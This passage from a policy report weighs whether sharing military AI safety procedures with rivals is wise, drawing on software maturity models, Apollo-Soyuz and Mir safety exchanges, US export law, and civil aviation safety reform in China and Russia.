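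Harter, Kemerer and Slaughter (2011), in *Does Software Process Improvement Reduce the Severity of Defects?*, provide stronger evidence. They followed one company for twenty years as it built an inventory management system and climbed from level 1 to level 5. They analysed 7,545 defects and estimated what share were severe, meaning that the software crashed or failed to do its job. The figures here are for defects found before the customer accepted the software:

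| Type of project | Severe share at level 1 | Severe share at level 5 |
|---|---|---|
| More complex | 66% | 45% |
| Simpler | 61% | 60% |
| Larger | 69% | 44% |
| Clear requirements | 64% | 47% |

Better procedures helped little at this stage when requirements were unclear, but they also reduced the share of severe defects among those that users found later, regardless of how clear the requirements were. Image classifiers seem to have unclear requirements, since nobody can write down exactly what makes a vessel look like a naval craft. The study covers a single company, but a 2010 briefing from NDIA reports a similar result at a defence-industry organization, which had 62.5 percent fewer high-severity defects at level 5 than at level 3. That figure comes from the model's own makers, and the organizations chose which results to report.

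Sharing a safety procedure can improve a rival's military capability, and some procedures do this more than others. If a patrol boat's image classifier has a 12 percent error rate in rough water, a rule requiring engineers to test it there will lead them to the problem. They may then collect better training images and produce a boat that can find warships in a storm. A rule naming the official who must accept the risk would not improve the classifier. A cautious state could share its approval rules more freely than its testing rules, but it would be withholding the rules that help engineers find hazards.

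### American models and Chinese military standards

China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), has its own capability maturity model, GJB 5000A (GJB is the prefix for national military standards). Kong and Yan's *Comparisons and Analyses Between RTCA DO-178B and GJB5000A* (2010) describes it as the domestic model for military software, which assessors use to judge defence companies. The PLA General Armament Department's *General requirements for military software quality assurance* (2013) lists it among its references.

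The Chinese standard GJB 5000 clearly shows American influence, though exactly what it borrowed is harder to prove. It has the same name as the Carnegie Mellon model and also ranks organizations by level. *Application of Military Software Development CMM in Software Project Management* (Han, 2013), written by an engineer in a PLA unit, proposes a military maturity model with explicit reference to the CMM. *Construction of the Grade-3 System for GJB5000A-2008* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2014), which explains how to reach the third level, draws on Chinese research about the CMM and CMMI. None of this shows which text GJB 5000 was based on, but the same idea is unlikely to have arisen independently.

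Other Chinese standards cite their foreign sources more openly. GJB 899A, a reliability testing standard, includes parts that its drafters modified to follow the US military handbook MIL-HDBK-781A, according to Code of China's English edition, *GJB899A 2009* (2009). The PLA General Armament Department's *Quality management systems requirements* (2009), a military standard, builds on ISO 9001, the international quality management standard. Chinese industry also uses the American software model directly. CMMI Institute's *AVIC DIGITAL CORPORATION LTD* (2023) records a level 5 appraisal for a software subsidiary of China's state-owned aircraft manufacturer.

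A rival can evidently adopt foreign procedures without any exchange of weapon designs, which supports the first premise. Such procedures can improve software quality, but the gains were measured among users of the original model, so they don't establish what effect GJB 5000A had on Chinese weapons.

One Chinese project suggests that the PLA has gained capability from better procedures. *Enabling Information-Based System of System Operations* (Pollpeter, Anderson et al., 2014) studies the PLA's integrated command platform, which lets the services share information. Earlier command systems had suffered because software developers did not know what their military clients needed. From 2003, a PLA research institute had military experts set the requirements, technical experts build the system and separate test units check the results. The institute worked through more than 1,000 requirements documents.

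After six years the PLA had its first command system that could link all the services, though some units complained about it in testing. The procedure was only part of the reason, as Pollpeter and colleagues also credit reused software and competitive hiring. They do not trace the method to American standards. Still, a separate test unit is something a safety adviser would recommend, and here it helped a military prepare to fight joint operations.

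### The objection that the procedures are already public

The Department of Defense's *System Safety Program Requirements* (1993), the 1993 edition of MIL-STD-882, carries a notice allowing unlimited distribution. Paulk, Curtis and colleagues (1993) released *Capability Maturity Model for Software, Version 1.1* on the same terms a month later. The Department of Defense describes the hazard method in the 2012 edition of MIL-STD-882 as "standard, generic". If China has had such standards for years, an American offer to share procedures may come too late to matter.

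China also has written procedures for system safety. An aerospace standard available in English from Code of China lists safety tasks that teams adapt to each product, and it refers to a 1997 Chinese military handbook on system safety. A blank American form would give engineers who already use these documents a few good questions at most.

The usual reply is that nobody publishes the experience of running a procedure. The company that Harter and colleagues studied took more than fourteen years to reach level 5, and in the thirteenth year it slipped from level 3 back to level 2. Chinese specialists had already recommended the Chinese command platform's division of labour between military experts, engineers and test units, but the platform appears to be the first large project to make it work. Collecting records isn't enough either. *Research on Aerospace Software Quality Improvement Based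 on Software Test Data Analysis* (2024), which has a co-author in a Chinese air force equipment office, identifies underused test data as a problem in managing the quality of aerospace software.

The United States gives its allies more than documents. *Military AI Cooperation Toolbox* (Stanley-Lockman, 2021) lists bilateral test and evaluation agreements with eleven countries, including Australia, France and the United Kingdom, but no rivals. Under these agreements, the Pentagon can post staff to a partner's test facilities, and the countries can pay to use each other's sites. Their engineers can watch a test procedure in use and ask why it is done that way.

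This reply gives the sharing state something to offer, but much of the experience, such as the arguments engineers had over real log entries, is technical content. Some experience concerns people more than machines, including how many reviewers a programme needs, how long officials take to sign, and what excuses managers give for leaving a hazard unresolved. A state can describe this without mentioning a weapon. It can also teach with a fictional system, as Nagy and Sivapragasam did with their two robots. Neither method would pass on the tacit knowledge that people pick up only by working together.

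### Legal limits in the United States

American law restricts both official and private exchanges. Section 1201 of the National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2000 bars the secretary of defense from authorizing contact with the PLA if it would create a national security risk through "inappropriate exposure" to any of twelve subjects. These include surveillance and reconnaissance operations, joint warfighting experiments, military-related technology transfers and the release of classified or restricted information. Another covers "other advanced capabilities" of the US armed forces, which could easily include military AI. The law exempts search-and-rescue and humanitarian operations but has no exemption for accident prevention.

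The exposure must also be inappropriate and create a risk, so the subject alone does not decide the matter. This leaves room for talks about procedures, but officials have little incentive to hold them, because Congress may blame them for a leak and nobody will notice if the talks prevent an accident.

Section 1201 does not cover companies, universities or private experts in unofficial talks. They have to follow export rules, chiefly the State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations. These control "technical data", which is information needed to design, build, test, operate or repair items on the US Munitions List. They also control "defense services", which include helping or training foreigners to do those things. The State Department's policy is to refuse licences for China. Public information and general engineering principles commonly taught in universities do not count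 as technical data. If the unarmed patrol boat falls under the Commerce Department's control list instead, that department's restrictions on the related technology apply. Bucknall and colleagues observe that few existing screening tools address the specifics of a given technology, so an AI researcher with a hazard form may get little guidance from them.

Applied to the patrol boat, the rules would probably work out as follows, though a government lawyer might draw some of the lines elsewhere:

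| Stage | Defense Department contact with the PLA | Private American experts |
|---|---|---|
| Full entry | Prohibited | Prohibited without a licence, which the government would almost certainly refuse |
| Entry without system details | Probably prohibited, because it still describes a surveillance system | Probably prohibited, because it still describes how the controls work |
| Anonymous lesson | Possible if the department clears it for release | Allowed if it is public or states a general engineering principle |
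| Totals | Doubtful, because they may show how ready the boats are | Probably not technical data, but contracts or secrecy rules may forbid release |
| Blank form with instructions | Allowed if it is already public | Allowed if it is already public |

The rules on defense services apply even when all the information involved is public. An American engineer may post a blank hazard log online, but she would probably need a licence to help Chinese naval engineers complete it for an armed boat. The law is therefore strictest about the coaching, which is the part the rival can't already get. The Pentagon could get around this by publishing a complete log for a fictional boat, including the early mistakes and the reviewers' objections, for anyone to download, Chinese engineers included.

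## Safety assessments exchanged by the US, Soviet and Russian space programmes

On July 17, 1975, an American Apollo spacecraft docked with a Soviet Soyuz in orbit, and the crews visited each other's cabins. Before the flight, engineers on each side had to convince the other that their spacecraft was safe to dock with and enter. To do this they exchanged written safety assessments, even though it was during the Cold War and both governments were guarding their missile technology. NASA worked with the Russians again in the 1990s, when American astronauts lived on the Russian space station Mir. In both programmes, the engineers shared technical information as well as procedures.

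### The Apollo-Soyuz safety reports

The two governments agreed on the flight at a summit in Moscow in May 1972. They set up working groups on subjects such as docking, communications and life support, each with an American and a Soviet chair. Each country drafted safety reports on its own spacecraft for the other to review. NASA (2010), in *NASA Astronauts on Soyuz*, describes seven reports on the Soviet craft:

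| Subject of the report | Some of what it told NASA |
|---|---|
| Docking latches | How the design and control circuits prevented an accidental release |
| Propulsion and control | The craft had two complete sets of thrusters, corrective engines and command sensors |
| Fire | Oxygen stayed at or below 31 percent of the cabin air, and engineers checked equipment at 40 percent |
| Explosive devices | How the circuits worked, and whether radio energy could set them off |
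| Cabin pressure | The air supply could keep up with a leak through a hole 5 millimetres wide |
| Manufacturing and testing | Which systems were new or modified, and how engineers had tested them |
| Radio commands | What protected the craft from accidental, distorted or missing commands |

These reports contained a good deal of technical content. Exchanging them was closer to sharing a full entry from the patrol boat's hazard log than to sharing the blank form. The Soviet Union could share this much partly because the reports covered only rendezvous, docking, crew transfer and undocking. Neither side formally reviewed the other's launch rocket, and the Soyuz rocket was descended from an intercontinental ballistic missile. The Soviets did tell NASA about a crewed launch in April 1975 that went wrong and ended in a successful abort.

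Apollo's powerful radio antenna might have set off the explosive devices that the Soyuz carried for jobs such as emergency separation. NASA put the power that a Soyuz device could safely absorb at 1.5 milliwatts, compared with 1 watt for Apollo's own devices, so the Soviet ones were more than 600 times as sensitive. To assess the danger, the engineers had to share design facts, because only the Americans knew the strength of the antenna and only the Soviets knew the sensitivity of the explosives.

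NASA added a limit on where the antenna could point. Soviet engineers then exposed a full-scale mock-up to radio energy and found a comfortable margin. With only a shared rule to check each craft's radio against the other's explosives, both teams would have known what to check but would still have needed each other's figures to do it.

### Bargaining over information

Soviet engineers needed their managers' approval before giving NASA anything, and NASA staff had to show that they needed the information for the mission. The Americans got the best results when they described part of Apollo first, such as its electrical system, and then asked for the same facts about the Soyuz. The Soviets sometimes refused the American material because they did not want to provide the same detail in return.

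A rival might refuse a gift of military safety procedures for the same reason. The sharing state could avoid this by publishing the procedures, because the rival could then use them without owing anything in return.

The exchange was also slow. *The Partnership*, NASA's history of the project, records that some Soviet material arrived up to nine months late, and that a safety report took six to nine months to prepare and negotiate. In June 1973 Soviet engineers were reluctant to hand over promised data on how the Soyuz would steer while docked, although one of them brought it to Houston the following month. Konstantin Bushuyev, the Soviet technical director, was surprised by how much the Americans disclosed in their own report, which according to *The Partnership* covered control problems on two earlier US flights, Gemini VIII and Apollo 13.

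NASA's safety office filled some of the gaps with reports of its own. One report, on the Soyuz electrical system, drew on lectures that a Soviet working group chairman had supplied for training flight controllers. This helped the astronauts, but it also shows that a state can't control how a rival uses the material it is given, since an intelligence analyst could have studied the same lectures.

Failures were a particularly sensitive subject. Glynn Lunney, the American technical director, wanted a detailed written account of the Soyuz 11 accident, which had killed three cosmonauts in 1971. He also questioned Bushuyev's claim that Salyut 2, a Soviet space station launched in April 1973, had flown a normal mission, because American ground tracking indicated that it had broken into many pieces. A state that hears about an accident with a rival's AI will often have no comparable evidence to check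 the account against.

American openness caused a different problem. The Soviets offered to tell NASA about a rehearsal flight five days in advance if NASA kept the news from the press until launch. *The Partnership* recounts that NASA declined because it did not want to withhold the information from the public. An AI incident channel could face the same problem if one government wants its reports kept secret and the other has to answer to a legislature.

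### A fire test and a Soviet fabric

Apollo's cabin held nearly pure oxygen, in which ordinary clothing burns easily, so NASA could not let cosmonauts enter in wool or cotton. The Soyuz used a mixture much closer to normal air, so its designers had less reason to worry about clothes. After long discussions, the Soviets agreed to test their equipment with the American flammability procedure.

NASA also offered the Soviets enough fireproof cloth to make new flight suits. They declined and developed their own, bringing successive samples to Houston for testing. The resulting cloth, called Lola, was better than the American one because it extinguished itself in pure oxygen, while the American cloth tended to burn slowly, according to *The Partnership*.

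This strongly supports the third premise, that a receiving state can reduce accidents without the sharing state's techniques. The Soviets accepted a test, refused the matching material and solved the problem themselves. But they had capable chemists and access to an American laboratory, and they could simply check whether the cloth stopped burning. A navy has no equally simple test for whether an image classifier is safe, and it would be very unlikely to send the classifier to a rival's laboratory.

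The Soviets may also have borrowed American quality control procedures. Charles Harrington, a member of NASA's Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, watched American and Soviet engineers test the docking systems in Moscow in November 1974. Both teams followed an inch-thick procedure manual, and every instruction was translated aloud. In a trip report attached to the panel's *Annual Report to the NASA Administrator* (1975), Harrington wrote that, as he understood it, the Soviets had copied much of their quality control on the project from the Americans and had modelled their record sheets on American ones. He thought they considered it a good procedure.

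That is one visitor's impression, but it suggests that a rival can learn something from a form. It also bears on the second premise, that shared procedures give little military advantage. Careful test records would be as useful in a missile factory as in a spacecraft factory, and Soviet engineers could have used the same record sheets in both, even if the safety reports left out rockets.

### What the safety panel could conclude about Soyuz

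The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, an independent body created after the 1967 fire that killed the crew of Apollo 1, advised NASA before crewed flights. Its review of the joint mission became more pressing in August 1974, when Soyuz 15 failed to dock with a Soviet space station. Senator William Proxmire, a critic of the mission, asked NASA for a complete safety review of the Soviet spacecraft. Bushuyev explained that the fault lay in an automatic docking system that the joint flight would not use. In December the Soviets flew Soyuz 16 as a full rehearsal of their part of the mission, almost perfectly.

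When the panel reported in February 1975, it had no first-hand data on how the Soviets managed the Soyuz programme. It relied on NASA staff who worked with the Soviets and had inferred some of what they knew. For example, Soviet engineers could say how each spacecraft differed from its design, so the Americans concluded that the Soviets must have a working system for tracking changes.

NASA staff had not seen a formal safety organization like their own in the Soviet programme. The Soviets made designers responsible for safety and relied on flight tests to prove the designs. The docking system was almost the only Soviet flight hardware that Americans had examined closely, according to the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel. They had also seen life-support equipment that the Soviets described as identical to what would fly.

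The panel nevertheless concluded that it could be about as confident in the crew's safety during the joint phase as on earlier American flights in Earth orbit. It cited the test record of the Soyuz systems involved and the planning for emergencies. It also pointed to the mission's design, which limited what the Soyuz could do to Apollo:

- The Soyuz would stay passive during most of the joint operations.
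- Apollo's engines were powerful enough to override the Soyuz and steer both craft.
- Apollo would launch only after a fully working Soyuz had reached orbit.

NASA, like the designers of the patrol boat's radar monitor, did not need to understand every component of the system it was guarding against. The panel could judge whether these limits would protect the American crew, even though it could not certify the Soyuz as a whole.

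Members of the panel also met Bushuyev in Houston. Lunney asked the panel's questions himself so that the meeting would not feel like an interrogation. His interpreter had to explain that the panel had no connection with US intelligence, because Russian uses one word, *bezopasnost'*, for both safety and security (*The Partnership*). The Chinese word *anquan* also has both meanings, so American and Chinese officials discussing "AI safety" could have the same misunderstanding.

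NASA's deputy administrator, George Low, still had one worry after the final joint review in May 1975, which was that no single person would command both spacecraft or both control centres. The teams had written procedures for every emergency they could think of, but Low was not convinced that they would agree on how to handle one they had missed.

### Shared safety work on Mir

American and Russian engineers worked together more closely after the Soviet Union collapsed. Under a 1992 agreement between the two governments, the US Space Shuttle would dock with Mir and an American would live there. The governments later expanded the plan to several long stays. NASA also got information about the Soyuz more easily than it had in the 1970s. The spacecraft's manufacturer, NPO-Energia, hoped to sell it to NASA as a lifeboat for a planned American space station.

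In March 1993 NASA approved a safety policy for the joint missions, under which each country would accept and trust the other's safety programme. Engineers would identify the differences between the two systems and analyse the hazards of combined operations. They could examine a specific issue in more detail, but neither side would repeat all of the other's work. NASA was stricter about the docking mechanism it bought from Russia, which had to meet the Shuttle's safety requirements. Any deviation had to be reported.

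The Joint Safety Assurance Working Group handled this work and prepared hazard reports for the Shuttle's visits. According to the *Phase 1 Program Joint Report* (Nield and Vorobiev, 1999), the chairs of the programme's working groups usually spoke by telephone every week and could sign binding records of their agreements. Groups that kept the same chairs did best. Russia rarely changed its chairs, but NASA replaced some of its so often that their groups became less effective. This suggests that some of the groups' knowledge was tacit and left with the people who held it.

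The US and Russia divided up safety work differently. Russian engineers told NASA that they did not require a separate safety programme because they treated safety as part of quality and reliability, and they liked to say that safety "is assured primarily by reliability". NASA's safety analysts concentrated on preventing dangerous situations. The Russians did much of that work under the heading of reliability and used safety analysis mainly to plan for emergencies. If NASA had asked only for Russia's safety analysis, it could have received a set of emergency plans and missed most of the preventive work.

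A focus on reliability can also miss hazards that involve no malfunction, such as a foreign captain firing on a patrol boat that is working as designed.

### Certificates and flight records

Each instrument or assembly on a Russian spacecraft came with a "passport", a certificate that recorded its tests and acceptance for crewed flight. The chief designer and a Defence Ministry representative who had checked the hardware during production both had to sign for its acceptance. The designer could overrule the ministry but almost never did. NASA could learn all of this without seeing a circuit diagram, but the reliability of the certificates depended on the people who signed them.

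NASA relied on Russia's safety process when Norman Thagard became the first American to launch on a Soyuz, in March 1995. The joint hazard reports did not cover his flight because the two sides had agreed that Russia was responsible for the safety of Americans travelling to and from Mir on its spacecraft. NASA officials attended the Russian readiness reviews, and Thagard trained as a full crew member.

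Such training taught astronauts how to operate the Soyuz but not everything about how it worked. Kenneth Bowersox, who returned to Earth on one in 2003, later said that he did not know all the conditions that would trigger a launch abort.

Each partner in the International Space Station routinely certifies that its own vehicles are ready to fly, and Russia presents its certification to a NASA-led review. NASA's safety panel also reviewed Russian hazard reports on the Soyuz, including three requests to depart from the station's requirements, and NASA made its own estimates of the danger from orbital debris. NASA calls the approach "trust but verify" and concedes that it relied more on trust than on verification.

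A record of 186 flights helped NASA assess the Soyuz's reliability in April 1997. NASA estimated that a Soyuz lifeboat would succeed about 99.1 percent of the time, close to the manufacturer's claim of 98 to 99 percent. A military AI system may have no comparable record when it enters service, and retraining can make part of its earlier record irrelevant.

Russia shared technical details after a failure in August 1997. As a Soyuz returned from Mir, its landing rockets fired when the capsule dropped its heat shield, instead of just above the ground, so the crew landed harder than usual. Moisture in the connectors had caused a short circuit that bypassed the height sensor. The Russian chair of the safety working group told NASA about the cause and the correction, then gave a detailed briefing on the landing system and its safeguards. NASA needed to know whether the same thing could happen to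 its own astronauts, so a summary of how Russia had run the investigation would have been less useful.

### The 1997 fire and collision

Two worse accidents had happened on Mir earlier that year. On February 23, a device that produced oxygen by burning a solid chemical caught fire with six people on board, including the American astronaut Jerry Linenger. The flames blocked the way to one of the two Soyuz craft the crew would have needed to escape. Nobody was seriously hurt. Officials first said the fire had lasted about 90 seconds, but Linenger said it lasted about 14 minutes.

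On June 25, the Mir commander was steering an uncrewed cargo ship towards the station by remote control in a test when it hit the Spektr module and punctured the hull. The crew, which included the American Michael Foale, sealed off the module before the rest of the station lost too much air. A similar test in March had failed when the commander lost the video picture and the cargo ship flew past the station. Russian managers tried the manoeuvre again despite that warning.

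The joint hazard reports covered the Shuttle's visits to Mir, and no Shuttle was there during the fire or the collision. The fire began in Russian equipment and the collision happened during a Russian test, both parts of the work that NASA had largely accepted on trust. Detailed joint analysis of dockings between American and Russian spacecraft therefore did not protect an American astronaut on the station from the risks of a docking between two Russian ones.

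James Sensenbrenner, chairman of the House Science Committee, opposed sending more astronauts to Mir, and NASA's inspector general raised safety concerns. In September, after internal and outside reviews, NASA's administrator, Daniel Goldin, approved the next stay. Nield and Vorobiev's report, written by programme members from both sides, describes the growth of trust as the programme's greatest benefit and says that the teams learned to support each other through several emergencies. That is an achievement, but their cooperation after the collision does not show that their procedures could have prevented it.

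Something similar happened on the International Space Station. The Soyuz hazard reports that NASA's panel reviewed covered the craft only from its approach to the station until its departure. Two Soyuz craft launched in 2007 had modules that failed to separate properly after that point, on the way home. Both descended more steeply than planned, which typically subjects a crew to 8 to 10 times the force of gravity instead of 4 or 5.

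### What could carry over to military AI

Each side in the space programmes had its own people at risk, so a Soviet engineer who hid a faulty latch from NASA could have killed cosmonauts as well as astronauts. Militaries have no joint AI mission, and a state may even benefit if its rival's weapons fail. A certificate from a rival's defence ministry therefore deserves less trust than a Soyuz passport did. The later US-Russian exchanges on nuclear warhead safety are a closer match in this respect, because they involved no shared crew either.

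Rival machines do meet, however, as when two navies operate uncrewed patrol boats in the same waters. Each boat may react to the other's movements in ways that neither navy has tested. The navies could agree on a minimum distance, a maximum closing speed and a signal that a boat has lost contact with its operator. Like the precautions on Apollo-Soyuz, these rules would limit what one machine could do to the other without requiring either side to explain how its machine works. Each navy could also check from its own ships whether the other was following the rules.

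Such an agreement would have the same weakness as the Mir hazard reports. It would cover encounters between the boats but not a fault in one side's early-warning system, which could be far more dangerous.

Another option, modelled on the flammability test, is for the sharing state to publish a test and let the rival find its own way to pass it. For the patrol boat, the test could require staged approaches to small wooden boats in rough water, with a record of every attempt. The rival could design its own monitor and run the trials in private. It would have to set its own pass mark, and the sharing state would probably never see the results.

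## Safety management in civil aviation in China and Russia

Countries share safety procedures in civil aviation on a far larger scale than in Apollo-Soyuz, a single mission that engineers spent three years preparing for. The United States, China and Russia all belong to ICAO, the UN aviation agency, whose rules on managing safety describe how organizations should work and contain no facts about particular aircraft. If such procedures prevent accidents by themselves, the effect should be visible in airline safety records.

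### What Annex 19 asks for

The rules are in Annex 19 to the Chicago Convention, which took effect on November 14, 2013. According to the reference article *ICAO Annex 19, Safety Management*, most of its provisions came from six older annexes, but it also extended safety management to companies that design and build aircraft.

Each airline must run a safety management system, meaning standing arrangements for finding hazards, controlling risk, checking that controls work and learning from events. ICAO's *Annex 19* (2013) divides the system into four components. Suppose an airline's crews often approach a mountain airport too fast:

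- *Safety policy and objectives.* The airline makes a senior executive answerable for safety and sets a target for reducing fast approaches.
- *Safety risk management.* Analysts find the pattern in flight data, judge how badly such an approach could end, and have crews start slowing down earlier.
- *Safety assurance.* The analysts check later flights to see whether the change worked.
- *Safety promotion.* Instructors teach the new method and explain the reason for it.

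Governments need a similar programme. In its *Safety Management Manual*, ICAO expects them to make sure that airlines and other companies run their systems properly. Under the annex, governments study accidents and also look for hazards before anything goes wrong, according to the leaflet *Safety Management, SMS & SSP*.

The manual also recommends documenting each hazard with its consequences, risk assessment and controls, often in a register. The register is similar to the patrol boat's hazard log, but it is civilian, and ICAO expects organizations to use it to exchange safety information. An airline loses little if a competitor learns that one airport is difficult to approach.

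Nothing in the four components tells the airline how fast its aircraft should fly on the approach. That figure comes from the manufacturer's manual.

### How ICAO scores a state

ICAO audits governments, and leaves the airlines to them. Its auditors work through a standard list of questions, 790 of them in the edition they used from 2022 to 2024. ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach* gives the formula for a state's score:

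Score (%) = satisfactory questions ÷ applicable questions × 100

A state that satisfies 525 of 700 applicable questions scores 75 percent. Every question has the same weight, so an outdated regulation lowers the score as much as a failure to inspect an airline. ICAO also calculates a separate score for the questions that matter most to operational safety.

The questions cover eight "critical elements" of a government's oversight. These are the average scores of 159 states:

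| Critical element | 2014 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Aviation law | 73.9% | 78.3% |
| 2. Operating regulations | 65.8% | 74.9% |
| 3. Government agencies and their functions | 60.8% | 72.6% |
| 4. Qualified technical staff | 48.5% | 63.2% |
| 5. Technical guidance and tools | 63.8% | 71.7% |
| 6. Licensing and certification | 69.4% | 74.0% |
| 7. Surveillance of airlines and others | 58.6% | 63.1% |
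| 8. Resolution of safety issues | 55.1% | 57.1% |

The first five elements set up an oversight system, and the last three implement it. Scores on the first five rose by an average of 9.6 points in ten years, but scores on the last three rose by only 3.7. Governments evidently find it easier to pass laws and set up agencies than to get safety problems fixed. Auditors can check a corrected law or written procedure from ICAO's headquarters, but they have to visit the country to check many other corrections.

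Several analyses link these scores to accidents. The Flight Safety Foundation's magazine, AeroSafety World (2007), described an ICAO analysis that found a very strong relationship between weak oversight and a region's accident rate. However, the analysis compared only a handful of regions, which also differ in many other ways. *International Standardization Compliance in Aviation* (Spence, 2013) compared individual countries and found that fatality rates were lower in countries that complied more with ICAO standards. The result was statistically significant regardless of a country's wealth or the size of its airline industry.

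*International standardization compliance in aviation* (Spence, Fanjoy and colleagues, 2015), a later version of the work, again linked compliance to fatalities but also found associations with national income and population. ICAO's *State of Global Aviation Safety* (2011) reports that countries with more air traffic tend to score higher. A rich country with busy airports can afford new aircraft and good flight simulators as well as inspectors. Spence's finding makes it less likely that wealth explains everything, but it does not show how much of the benefit comes from the rules and how much from the equipment and training that usually accompany them.

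These studies also did not measure safety management as Annex 19 defines it, since they all predate it or barely overlap with it. ICAO first made state safety programmes a separate audit area in its 2024 list of questions, for use in audits from July 2025.

### China's airlines from the 1990s

Pasztor's (2007) Wall Street Journal article *How China Turned Around A Dismal Air-Safety Record* reports that Chinese airlines were arguably the most dangerous in the world for much of the 1990s. Crashes killed 550 people over one period of several years. Fuller's *China's Air Safety Overhaul* reports that by the late 2000s, Chinese airlines had a lower fatal-accident rate than those of Europe or the United States.

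Much of the foreign help came from the FAA, the US regulator. Kraus (2010), in *Celebrating a History of Excellence*, the agency's own history of the relationship, dates the first course for Chinese officials to 1982. It lasted five weeks and covered airworthiness, meaning whether an aircraft is fit to fly. China's regulator, the CAAC, later remodelled itself on the FAA. The table combines Kraus's account with Fuller's and with a magazine column from 2007:

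| Period | Foreign help | Chinese regulator | Airline safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986–1994 | Formal agreement with the FAA; training in airworthiness and air traffic control; FAA office in Beijing | Stopped running airlines day to day; the country had 40 of them by 1994 | Repeated fatal crashes |
| 1995–2001 | Free training from Boeing and Airbus; help with rewriting the rules; joint safety review with the FAA | Met international oversight standards but needed more resources to keep up with growth | Crash rates stayed high |
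| 2002–2007 | US-China Aviation Cooperation Program; foreign investigators at crash sites | New head with power to shut down airlines and dismiss officials | Last airline accident in 2004 |

The middle row fits the idea that procedures prevent accidents least well. In March 1997 the joint review found that the CAAC met the international standards for safety oversight, and China had also received a good deal of foreign advice. Fuller nevertheless describes crash rates as "stubbornly high" in the late 1990s, when the industry was growing fast.

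Safety management changed under Yang Yuanyuan, who ran the CAAC from 2002 to 2007. China's leaders held him accountable for safety targets but gave him wide freedom in how to meet them. Yasuda's *Explaining Policy Failure in China* describes how Yang introduced safety checklists for pilots and ground staff, closed routes and airports, and delayed deliveries of new aircraft. Slowing the industry's growth helped him see where problems were emerging. Airlines that ignored the new standards risked losing their licences.

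Yang was still restraining growth in 2007, when traffic rose 19.5 percent in six months. AeroSafety World's *President's Message* (2007), by the head of the Flight Safety Foundation, praised him for holding safety constant and letting the rate of growth vary. Yang also raised the standards for promotion to captain. He liked to tell the story of a Boeing 767 whose nose gear collapsed during boarding in Beijing because of a crew mistake. Most of the staff involved were trainees.

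The column is less convincing on cause and effect. It says Chinese regulators had already slowed growth about a decade earlier, and calls it no coincidence that there had been no airline accident since 2004. But crashes continued for years after that first slowdown. The record is also too short for precise comparisons. China Economic Review's *We hit what*, an undated article, counted three fatal crashes by Chinese carriers in four years and 17 in the United States, which had almost ten times as many airliners. The Chinese rate per airliner was therefore about 1.8 times the American one, but one fewer Chinese crash would have lowered that to about 1.2 times. After 2004, the next fatal crash of a Chinese airliner was in 2010, and the one after that was flight 5735 in 2022.

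### Jeffrey Ding's explanation

China often leads the world on measures of safety in civil aviation and nuclear power. Experts usually associate safety in such industries with democratic institutions and a free press, which make violations harder to hide, but China has neither. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, studies why China has done better than expected. He told AI2050, the fellowship programme that supports his research, that the FAA held up China as a model when it was trying to help India.

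One of Ding's early hypotheses concerns international industry associations. A crash by one airline makes passengers nervous about others, so airlines with good records have a reason to help those with bad ones. The associations let companies compare their safety data in private. Poor performers then face pressure from their peers but not from newspapers. Ding thinks this private shaming may work better than public shaming in high-risk industries, though the secrecy makes it hard to study.

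Aviation workers feared punishment for admitting mistakes. The American system protects people who report them, while Ding's early interviews suggest that China instead increased the punishment for staying silent. He believes this led to equally rigorous reporting.

Yasuda's interviews cast some doubt on that. Boeing's chief adviser in China told him in 2013 that no pilot there would talk about a problem, for fear of being fired. Both accounts could be right. An airline can punish a pilot for hiding a hard landing, because the flight recorder will show it, but not for keeping quiet about a taxiway that confused her if nobody else knows. A navy could use the Chinese approach when its patrol boat's radar monitor makes an emergency stop and saves the data, but not to discover that an operator had stopped looking at the pictures.

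### Separating the causes in China

Annex 19 cannot have caused the improvement, because it took effect years later, although some of its provisions already existed in older annexes. American-built aircraft alone don't explain it either, because the CAAC was already flying a Boeing 747 to San Francisco in 1981, before the improvement.

Newer aircraft may still have helped a great deal. China's fleet doubled between 1996 and the end of 2006, to 1,039 aircraft, so at least half of them must have joined it in that decade. According to China Economic Review, Chinese airliners were about 7 years old on average and American ones about 13. A modern airliner can warn its crew of a mountain ahead, and an airline that buys one gets this protection without needing to know how to design the warning system.

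Training is just as hard to separate from the procedures. Boeing and Airbus taught pilots, air traffic controllers and other flight staff, and Yang arranged for Chinese officials to work alongside their American and European counterparts. These exchanges could also pass on tacit knowledge. In 2004, the FAA founded the US-China Aviation Cooperation Program with a US government trade agency and American companies. The program also paid for classes, and 35 Chinese executives attended its first management course.

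The regulator's new power came closest in time to the improvement, and Fuller gives it much of the credit. The Asterisk interview *China's Policy Failures* credits the CAAC's trial projects, along with help from Boeing, Airbus and airlines. China's experience suggests that rules, good aircraft and foreign training did not prevent crashes until someone could enforce the rules. It doesn't show that a strong regulator would have succeeded without the aircraft and the training, because Yang had both.

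Yang's limits on growth are the best example of a procedure that required little technical knowledge. A regulator who does not know why accidents are happening can still reduce the number of flights until training catches up. Chinese air traffic controllers were similarly cautious. An airline executive told Yasuda that they kept aircraft about three minutes apart, when 90 seconds would have been usual. This spacing contributed to flight delays, which averaged 43 minutes in China and 27 worldwide, as did military control of at least 70 percent of the airspace. The patrol boat's 3-metre wave limit similarly keeps the system out of conditions that its engineers don't yet understand.

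American help also improved Chinese products. When the manufacturer of the Y-12, a small transport aircraft, applied for American certification in 1992, it had to modify the design to meet US requirements. The FAA certified the new version in 1995, which allowed China to export it to the United States. Several air forces also fly the Y-12. The US trade agency later paid for advice to the CAAC on certifying the ARJ-21, a Chinese regional jet. These transfers included much more than written procedures, but they show that a safety requirement can make a rival's aircraft better and easier to sell.

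### Russia after 2022

In Russia the order was reversed. Procedures and Western support were both in place, and then the support stopped. An ICAO programme for Russia and eleven neighbouring countries had worked since 2001 to harmonize safety regulations and provide training. It had one person and about $100,000 a year, according to ICAO's 2011 report. Boeing and Airbus paid for it.

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the United States and the European Union banned exports of aircraft and parts to Russia. Boeing and Airbus stopped supplying parts and technical support to Russian airlines. Bermuda, which had registered many of the airlines' foreign-owned jets, suspended the jets' airworthiness certificates because it could no longer oversee them. Russia moved the jets to its own register and kept flying them. Later that year ICAO declared a "significant safety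 concern" about Russia's oversight, a warning it reserves for its most serious audit findings.

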